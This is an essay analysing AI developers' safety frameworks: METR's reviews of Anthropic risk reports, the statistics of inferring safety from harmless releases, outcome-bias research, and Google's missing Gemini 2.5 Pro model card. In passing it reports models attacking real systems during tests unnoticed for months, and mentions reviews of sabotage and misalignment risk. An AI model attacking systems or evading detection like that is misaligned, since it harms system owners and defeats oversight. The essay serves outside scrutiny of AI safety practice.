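Anthropic's models were by then scoring so well on most of its autonomy tests that the results could rule out little, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. In the invented example above, the right decision changes between 0.1 and 2 per cent and again above 12 per cent, and a survey of this kind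 could not have distinguished those cases.

METR also thought the survey's wording could lead people to understate what the model could do. The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help rule in or rule out a higher safety level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Based on its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people judge such effects accurately.

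Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the others, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges. METR listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) advises readers to consult the original review, which deals with the report as METR received it.

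The argument also had gaps unrelated to the survey. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the experiments and engineering while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

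METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report, METR would likely have disagreed. Anthropic could not have cited those months of public use in February, because they had not happened yet. So by the spring METR had better reasons to believe the conclusion than Anthropic had given when publishing it.

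Staff could have given the same survey answers about a model with a 30 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, and Anthropic would then have had the same grounds for calling the risk very low. The critics want an assessment that would have come out differently if the model had been dangerous. Someone defending Anthropic could reply that the risk really was very low and that METR's complaint is about how Anthropic argued for that conclusion, but this reply underestimates the problem with the survey.

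METR's own grading is more lenient than that. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue is severe enough that METR disagrees with the report's key conclusion, and it found none here. But it said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. So METR judged the same survey less harshly because it had other evidence that the model was not dangerous. That makes sense for a reviewer deciding how worried to be, but it is less suitable for judging whether Anthropic had done its work properly in February.

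METR's later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the corresponding section of the August 2026 Risk Report, which deals with the models Anthropic had as of July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

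These two findings are compatible, and together they show a weakness in the low-risk defence. A model should cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. Anthropic accepted in its February report that it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its models could not automate research. A company that overlooked such a threshold could correctly say that its models were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe, but it would still have missed the signal to start preparing for models that might be more dangerous.

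METR's verdict on the July models also came 113 days after the date it covered. A measured ability that doubles every four months grows by about 90 per cent in roughly that time. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. METR had not missed a deadline, and it published a separate assessment of the situation in October alongside the review. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read that assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Even a careful outside review can therefore be accurate about models that the company has already moved beyond.

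### Evidence that exists before anyone publishes it

A defender may object that critics are judging companies by what they publish. The people who approved a release may have had evidence that outsiders had not seen, and this could be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published late.

METR's experience gives the objection some support, because Anthropic clearly had more evidence than the public could read. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and other materials. For METR's March 2026 review of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic provided five passages withheld from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

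The review of the February report is a better test, because in it METR explained how much the private evidence had helped. Anthropic shared details of how its staff used the model, results from a general index of capabilities, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR called this meaningful additional evidence that the risk was lower, but said it still needed evidence from outside the company before it could consider the risk very low. So Anthropic knew more than it had published, but what it showed METR was not enough to make its case. Anthropic may have had further evidence that METR never saw, but it can't get credit for that evidence without showing it to someone.

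Anthropic has good reasons not to publish all the information relevant to its safety work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company explains that some of this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. An evaluator with that access could check what the company knew and when, for instance by reading the analysis that staff had before a release. That would settle many arguments about missed steps that outsiders can't settle from published documents.

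Access has varied a good deal between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details could help other developers speed up too.

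METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This weakens the claim that a company can skip a formal test because its staff already know the answer. When people with full access interpret the same evidence differently, a company under pressure to launch can easily choose the interpretation that lets it go ahead. A scheduled test makes that harder if the company has decided beforehand which result would stop the release.

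## How much a harmless outcome shows about the risk taken

When a developer skips a test, outsiders never learn what it would have found, but they can watch what happens after the release. A year without an attack is some evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to cause visible trouble. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would also get through a year without visible trouble.

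### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave a method for finding the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a record of no bad events.

Suppose each of *n* releases has the same chance *p* of causing harm, and the releases are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject a value of *p* as too high if it would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is therefore the value that solves

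(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Long records allow a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for records of more than 30 patients; shorter records need the exact formula.

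| Harmless releases in a row | Exact 95% upper limit on the risk per release | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | does not apply |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A single harmless release rules out almost nothing. After ten harmless releases in a row, a company can rule out a risk above 26 per cent per release, and after 20 it can rule out a risk above 14 per cent. It would need 149 to rule out a risk of 2 per cent and about 3,000 to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000.

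Critics can also misuse these figures. If they treat the upper limit, which is a worst case, as the best estimate, they can end up with odd advice. In the previous section's invented example, a test was worth running only if the chance of danger was between roughly 0.4 and 12 per cent. A cautious analyst who used the upper limit of 26 per cent would conclude that the test was useless, because the company should add safeguards whatever the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits in later decisions may backfire in this way.

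Combining worst-case estimates can also overstate the total risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a company has made ten releases without harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and works out an upper limit of 26 per cent per release for each. If it combines these limits as independent risks, it gets a 59 per cent chance of at least one harm per release. But since none of the ten releases caused any of the three harms, the same record limits the chance of any harm to 26 per cent.

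*The Role of Informative Priors* recommends that analysts instead state what they believed beforehand, with reasons, and then revise that belief. They can't avoid this by choosing a supposedly neutral starting point, because there are several and they give different results. If an analyst starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, the average risk after ten harmless releases is 8.3 per cent. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, it is 4.5 per cent.

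### Why AI releases fit the rule badly

The rule assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. Surgeons can roughly assume this for a standard operation, but developers release new models because the new ones can do more than the old. If the risk rises by a quarter with each release, ten harmless releases put an upper limit of 54 per cent on the risk of the tenth, compared with 26 per cent if the risk were constant. If the risk doubles each time, the limit is 86 per cent, because most of the record comes from models that were too weak to do much harm. The company now has to decide about the eleventh model, which is riskier still.

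The rule also assumes that somebody notices every bad event. A surgeon usually finds out fairly soon if a patient has died. Someone who learned from a model how to grow a pathogen might not use the knowledge for a year or more, and investigators might never trace it back to the model. Companies can miss harm on their own systems too. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents in which the company's models attacked real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's own account, cited in the letter, the earliest was in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, so a count by the company in June would have found none.

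Unnoticed harm raises the upper limit on the risk. If people notice only half of all harmful releases, the limit after ten releases without visible harm is 52 per cent. If they notice a quarter or fewer, the same record sets no limit.

Releases are also not independent. A company tends to use the same filters, test methods and staff for several models in a row, so a flaw in any of these affects all those models. Suppose ten releases fall into two groups of five, and the models in each group are either all harmful or all harmless. The company then has only two independent trials, and the upper limit on the chance of harm is 78 per cent. The outcomes may also have a common cause outside the company. If no capable group has yet tried to build a weapon with an AI model's help, every release so far would have been harmless in that respect, whatever the models could do.

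### What one harmless outcome should do to a suspicion

Most disputes about a missed step concern a single release. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, suits a single case better than the rule of three does.

Suppose a company skipped a test, and other evidence suggests a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of causing no harm in its first year, because few people try to misuse it and fewer succeed. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and 90 of those would have a harmless year, as would all 900 safe models. So 90 of the 990 models with a harmless year would be dangerous. A harmless year therefore lowers the probability that the company's model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

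A harmless year changes the estimate of the risk only slightly, because everyone expected one. Before the release, even someone who distrusted the model could have been 99 per cent confident that the year would be harmless.

A test can be far more informative than a harmless year. Passing the test in the earlier example would lower a 10 per cent suspicion to 2.4 per cent. It would take about 14 harmless years to lower it that far, if each year were as informative as the first.

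Defenders of the company can fairly object that the 90 per cent is an assumption. If a dangerous model would almost certainly have caused trouble that somebody noticed, a harmless year is strong evidence of safety. The dispute is then about how hard anyone looked and how likely they were to find something.

### Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic

Anthropic investigated unusually thoroughly after it discovered the eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons filters on its contractors' traffic. The gap was a missing safeguard, not a missed test, but the company still had to answer the same question of whether the lack of known harm showed that the risk had been small. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

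Anthropic's monitoring raised no alarm about the 133 million exchanges at the time. But because logging was also off, it would have raised none however many of the roughly 50,000 contractors had misused the models. In the calculation above, a dangerous situation would have looked harmless 100 per cent of the time. The lack of alarms was therefore no evidence of safety, and Anthropic got evidence only when it went back to the raw transcripts.

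Claude Sonnet 5's review flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 9 per million exchanges. After Anthropic set aside those from its own teams, 440 remained. All but 62 of these came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers from a model so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. None showed clearly concerning misuse, but staff found what Anthropic calls a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

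The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its outside vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have suited their purpose. The job would have given them an innocent explanation for asking about pathogens, and their transcripts would have been among the 378 that staff only sampled. If the 30 sampled transcripts came from that group and none was concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic may have had other reasons to trust these exercises, such as records of who had assigned them.

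### How the limit depends on what one counts

The rule of three gives very different upper limits on the rate of misuse in the review depending on whether one counts exchanges or people. With no misuse in 133 million exchanges, the limit is about 1 in 44 million exchanges, but with no misuser among 50,000 people, it is about 1 in 17,000 people.

People are a better unit to count than exchanges, because exchanges by the same person are far from independent. People contributed an average of 2,660 exchanges each, and someone collecting information for a weapon would probably have had many suspicious conversations while everyone else had none. Even people are not fully independent, since a vendor that screened its recruits badly could have let in several members of the same group. Someone who wants to know how often a lapse like this ends in disaster would naturally count the entire gap as a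 single trial.

All these limits assume that the review caught every case of misuse. It could have missed some, for instance if a user split a dangerous question into many innocent-looking ones.

| What one counts | Limit if the review caught every case | Limit if it caught half | Limit if it caught a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million exchanges | 1 in 44 million | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 4.4 million |
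| 50,000 people | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1,700 |
| One eleven-month gap | 95% | no limit | no limit |

The limit also depends on what counts as misuse. If there were five of the ambiguous conversations, each with a different person who meant harm, the upper limit would rise from 3 misusers per 50,000 people to about 10.5.

At a rate of 1 in 17,000, another 50,000 contractors with access would include three misusers on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The review therefore leaves open the possibility that somebody would misuse the models during a second gap of the same size. It does make it unlikely that misuse was common, which Anthropic could not have claimed before it searched the transcripts.

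### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, the company raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

These judgements are compatible. The first is about whether anyone caused harm through the gap, and the review provides direct evidence on that. A risk rating has to cover what could have happened while the gap was open and nobody knew. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for, and the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The February rating had not accounted for any of this.

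The harmless outcome did not cancel out Anthropic's suspicion that it had other undiscovered gaps, because it was much weaker evidence about the quality of the safeguards than the discovery of this gap was. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the company had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its safeguards had many unknown gaps, and that it was three times as likely to find a gap like this one if they did. Finding the gap raises that chance to 25 per cent. If the clean review was 90 per cent as likely in a company with many gaps as in one with few, it lowers the chance only to 23 per cent.

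Anthropic had another reason to be wary of these platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models directly, and had used it on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without filters to block biological content. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. But the contractors had shown that vetted workers would break access rules, and Anthropic found out only because of the tip.

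### Experiments on outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey tested whether people can judge a decision without being swayed by its outcome. They described decisions to undergraduates, gave the chances of each outcome, and stressed that the students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The only extra information was the result. A student who judged the decision on its merits would give the same rating whether it ended well or badly.

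In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured decisions that turned out well.

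The second experiment includes a case close to the subject here, in which a doctor skips a test. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20 per cent. The available X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17 per cent. The doctor was right to skip the X-ray because it could not change the treatment, which makes this a pure example of the no-difference defence.

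On a scale from −30 to 30, the 41 students gave the doctor who skipped the X-ray an average of −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer, although the decision was the same. They rated a doctor who ordered the useless X-ray much higher, at 16.8 when there was no cancer and 11.2 when there was. So they tended to disapprove of skipping a test even when skipping it was correct, and the harmless outcome removed most of their disapproval.

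That last effect nearly disappeared in the fourth experiment, when Baron and Hershey repeated the case with fuller instructions and also asked for a prediction of the doctor's future competence. Students rated the decision to skip the test −10.5 when the patient did not have cancer and −11.0 when the patient did. The general bias remained, as the doctor who chose heart surgery was rated 18.6 after a success and 15.6 after a failure. There is therefore good evidence that outcomes influence how people judge risky decisions, but mixed evidence that they influence how people judge a decision to skip a test.

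*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer for consistency. On the original scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. This effect was larger than in 1988, though the different designs make the sizes hard to compare. Most participants openly thought that the outcome mattered. Only 44 said it should not count, and even they averaged 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

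Neither study included a group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome. The researchers could therefore show that people judge a decision more favourably after a success than after a failure, but not whether people give too much credit for success or too much blame for failure. If the bias consists mainly of blaming people for bad luck, it would do little to make the public lenient towards an AI company whose skipped safety test caused no harm.

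Taking outcomes into account is sometimes reasonable, as Baron and Hershey accept. When judges don't know what the decision-maker knew, the outcome gives them a clue, which they need more when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. Outsiders judging an AI developer are often in this position. If a model causes harm after a skipped test, they have some reason to suspect that the company had seen warning signs. That suspicion should fall if the model causes no harm, but only by the modest amount that Bayes' theorem implies. Baron and Hershey also observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well, so a harmless outcome may be the only clue outsiders ever get.

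### Experiments on near misses

Harmless outcomes can also change what people do next. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the manager who had succeeded and the one who had a near miss, but rated the manager who had failed significantly differently from both.

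In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect later choices. Participants ran a simulated operation, were paid according to how it went, and had to weigh progress against possible damage to a vehicle's wheels. The researchers gave everyone the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more readily. Its members felt the situation was less dangerous, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

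A run of lucky escapes can be a legitimate reason to think a failure less likely. If participants had taken more risk only because they had revised the probability as Bayes' theorem requires, their choice would have been reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that the main change was in how risky the situation felt to participants.

The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, later found the effect in people facing natural hazards. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane.

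Near misses do not always make people complacent. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) ran further experiments, including one about an oil rig in the path of a storm, to find out when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action. Much depended on how people interpreted the near miss. They made riskier decisions when they regarded near misses as disasters that did not occur, according to the paper's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

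Dillon's *Close encounters* describes contrary evidence from real storms, a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina. Hurricane Bertha had missed them in 1996, before Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dow and Cutter looked for signs that the false alarm had made residents less willing to evacuate and found none.

An organisation's leaders can also affect how its staff interpret a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. When NASA's leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the projects, the agency was more likely to recognise near misses rather than treat them as successes. This is only a correlation, and a common cause, such as a recent accident, could explain both.

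None of these studies involved AI developers, and they apply to a missed safety step only if luck played a part in the harmless outcome. A three-day delay in testing a model far below any threshold was not a near miss, and the company would be right not to feel more alarmed afterwards. The filter gap was much closer to a near miss, because any of 50,000 people could have used it. Anthropic became more cautious in response, the opposite of what most participants in the 2008 experiments did. The experiments are more worrying for lapses where nobody searches the records later, since the people involved may never learn they were lucky.

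### When a harmless record is good evidence

Developers can point out that every industry learns from experience. Airlines don't fully retest an aircraft type every day, and one that cites millions of safe flights is making a sound argument. By the same reasoning, when a company misses a step on a familiar kind of model, a long, closely monitored record without harm ought to count as some evidence that the risk was low.

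Monitoring adds to what a harmless outcome shows about the risk taken, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much. The table starts from the same 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous as before, and varies the chance that a dangerous model would have got through the period without anyone noticing harm.

| Chance that a dangerous model shows no harm | Suspicion after a harmless period |
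|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

With monitoring good enough to reach the fourth row, a harmless period is worth slightly more than a pass on the test in the earlier example. To claim that much, a company needs to meet several conditions:

- The monitoring would have picked up the harm in question, and soon enough to be part of the record. A company can check this by planting fake cases of misuse and counting how many its staff or filters find.
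- People had both the opportunity and the motive to cause the harm. A model that only a few trusted testers have used may have a clean record because none of them wanted to misuse it.
- The model now in question is no more capable than those in the record, and works with the same safeguards, tools and kinds of user.
- The record contains enough separate trials for the size of risk at issue. Ten releases cannot support a claim about a risk of 1 in 1,000.
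- The company handled the earlier models in the same way. If it fully tested all ten of them, their harmless record shows how tested models turn out. It says little about what happens when the company leaves the test out.

A company can make up for the shortage of trials by counting attempts at misuse as well as disasters. Suppose its filters log 200 genuine attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a later review finds that the filters stopped every one. By the rule of three, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that at most 1.5 per cent of such attempts get through. A handful of harmless releases would give a much looser limit, and they might have been harmless only because nobody attempted misuse. The 1.5 per cent limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the log, and a more skilful attacker might get past the filters undetected.

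How much a harmless record shows about risk also depends on the type of danger. The months of public use that helped reassure METR about Claude Opus 4.6 were good evidence about automated research, because a model doing the work of an entire research field would have been hard to hide. They would have been much weaker evidence about biological weapons, since one person can ask for help in private and may not act on it for years.

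## Whether a framework's credibility depends on keeping low-stakes steps

People outside an AI company can seldom check how dangerous its models are, so they rely on the company to follow its own framework. The framework is credible if they have good reason to expect the company to follow it. Most of their evidence is the company's past behaviour, and much of that behaviour consists of low-stakes steps. These are required steps that take little effort and are unlikely to reveal danger in the case at hand, such as publishing a model card for a model that staff have already tested.

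Some critics think a developer has to keep even low-stakes steps if it wants people to believe its larger promises. Others would judge it by whether it keeps a few major commitments and would forgive occasional lapses in the rest.

### The case for keeping every step

Anyone can check online whether a company published a model card on launch day, but it is much harder to check whether a model is dangerous, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the evidence was still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. If Anthropic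 can't settle the matter with full access to its own models, journalists and legislators have little hope of doing so, and dates and documents are among the few things they can verify.

A rule also gives outsiders little assurance if the company it binds can waive it. Suppose a framework requires a test before every release, but managers may grant themselves exceptions. They will probably follow the rule when they would have run the test anyway, and waive it when the test is inconvenient. Outsiders are then relying on the managers' judgement, just as they would without the rule.

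Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is the classic economic account of this problem. In one of its examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, however, the best policy is to protect them. Builders foresee this and build anyway. The government makes a sensible choice at each stage, but it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

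The same weakness affects a developer's promise to pause if a model crosses a capability threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. If that happens while competitors are close behind, continuing may look like the better choice even to people who made the promise sincerely. Anyone who foresees this will trust the promise less from the start, including the staff who are supposed to be building the safeguards. On the strict view, a company that waives small rules whenever they seem pointless gives people more reason to expect that it won't pause.

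Unexplained exceptions also make the rule harder to interpret. If a company finishes a quarterly test three days late and says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it treats three months as a limit or as a rough target. When xAI said that its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model, people had to guess which other models it might exempt. Anthropic avoided some of this confusion in 2024 by admitting its overrun and rewriting the interval, so readers knew which rule applied next.

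### Reputation and its limits

David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) why someone might keep a costly rule without being forced to. They imagined an established shop that faces a series of possible rivals. If a rival opens, the shop can start a price war or give way, and giving way is cheaper on any single occasion. If everyone knew that the shop's owner cared only about money, no rival would take the owner's threats seriously.

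Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the shop actually prefers to fight. An ordinary shop now has a reason to fight early rivals, because giving way once would reveal what it is. Suppose a rival gains as much from opening unopposed as it loses in a price war. In the model, it stays out if it thinks the chance that the shop prefers to fight is more than

(1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of rivals still to come, including itself.

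With ten rivals to come, a suspicion of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to keep the next one out. With three to come, the suspicion has to be 12.5 per cent, and the last rival stays out only if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent.

For an AI developer, each required step is like one of these encounters. As long as the company expects to need people's trust for years, it has good reason to keep even the steps it considers pointless, and a single deliberate lapse can do it serious harm. This supports the strict view. But the model also implies that a company with purely commercial motives will behave like a truly committed one for most of the game. The two behave differently only near the end, or when a single decision is worth more than all the trust the company could still earn. Whether to begin a pause that might last for years could be such a decision.

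The model also leaves out accidents. The shop always gives way on purpose, but a company may miss a deadline because someone misread a calendar. If outsiders can tell that the delay was an accident, the company should lose much less trust, so it has a reason to explain even a trivial delay.

### The case for concentrating on a few commitments

A framework with many small duties makes a careful company look unreliable. If staff complete each step on time 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a company with ten steps a year has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect record. With 60 steps, the chance falls to 30 per cent. The second company is just as careful as the first, but it will have a lapse to report in most years. Readers who often see such reports may stop paying attention and miss a serious breach among the trivial ones.

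Holden Karnofsky objects to excessive duties for other reasons. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these frameworks, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the February 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a framework should reduce risk as much as it can for the burden it puts on the business. The people who carry out its requirements are often those who care most about safety, so pointless tasks take them away from more useful work. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Over time, the burden may turn people against safety work in general.

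Karnofsky also describes how a commitment can work without being unbreakable. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on how it met its ASL-3 standard, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff later had to decide many times whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked. People often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He says this discouraged changes that increased risk but left the company free to make exceptions for good reasons.

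METR's original proposal for such frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it thought that others' continued scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted its other ways of preventing them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. This exception is compatible with trust because the admission would be embarrassing and might bring in regulators, so a company would be unlikely to use the clause for convenience.

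Like bad drafting, these are better reasons to amend a rule than to ignore it. Until the next revision, a trivial duty by definition takes little effort to perform. Lapses are easier to forgive in internal steps that don't affect outsiders, such as using one form instead of another. Publishing a model card may take the company just as little effort, but outsiders lose information if it doesn't.

### Breaches, exceptions and revisions

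A company that departs from its framework can do so in three ways, which affect its credibility differently.

| | What the company does | When outsiders learn of it | The rule next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Misses a step it still claims to follow | Afterwards, if at all | Unchanged |
| Disclosed exception | Announces that it will depart from a rule in one case | Before the deadline | Unchanged |
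| Formal revision | Replaces the rule | When the new text comes out | Different in every later case |

In 2024, Anthropic breached its framework by running tests after their deadline. It later disclosed the breach, together with a revision to the framework that would have made the same timing acceptable. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but admitting a breach later doesn't make it an exception, and outsiders had no chance to object before the deadline passed.

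Some departures are hard to place in the table. Under the policy it has had in force since July 2026, Anthropic must either keep to the safety practices it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. Since the reports come out three to six months apart, the public might not hear about a deviation until six months after it began. Anthropic would still be following its policy, but outsiders would get no more warning of the deviation than they get of a breach.

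A revision can tighten a framework as well as loosen it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In the February version, Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance. By July it promised them only to "a large number" of employees, at least 200, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff would get a version with minimal redactions. Outsiders can compare the February and July texts and decide whether the change matters, but they can't do that when a company quietly stops following a rule.

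### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. It published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets of promises that the omission appeared to break:

- **The White House, July 2023.** Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results of adversarial testing.
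- **The G7's Hiroshima code, October 2023.** Google agreed to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
- **The Seoul summit, May 2024.** Google made similar promises about disclosure and agreed to be open about how it assessed risks. It could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

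According to Nolan and Kahn, Google said in its April 2 reply that a report was "forthcoming" but did not give a date, explain the delay or claim the Seoul exception. Google published its first safety report on the model later that month, between two and five weeks after the launch. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Google's report as light on details.

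Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, made almost exactly the strict argument. He told Nolan and Kahn that companies are releasing models too quickly if they can't fulfil "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments". He argued that companies had volunteered these promises and that publishing a report was among the easiest to keep. He did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

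Google excused the card's absence by saying that it had finished its tests before the release, but the card would have been the main evidence for that claim. Google's defence would be stronger if outsiders could confirm the tests in another way. However, Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI systems.

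The strict view fits this case well. Google had little to gain by not explaining the delay, and if the tests were complete, the remaining work was mostly writing. At launch, it could have given a specific April date for the card and the reason for the wait. That would still have departed from its promises, but anyone could have checked whether Google met the new date.

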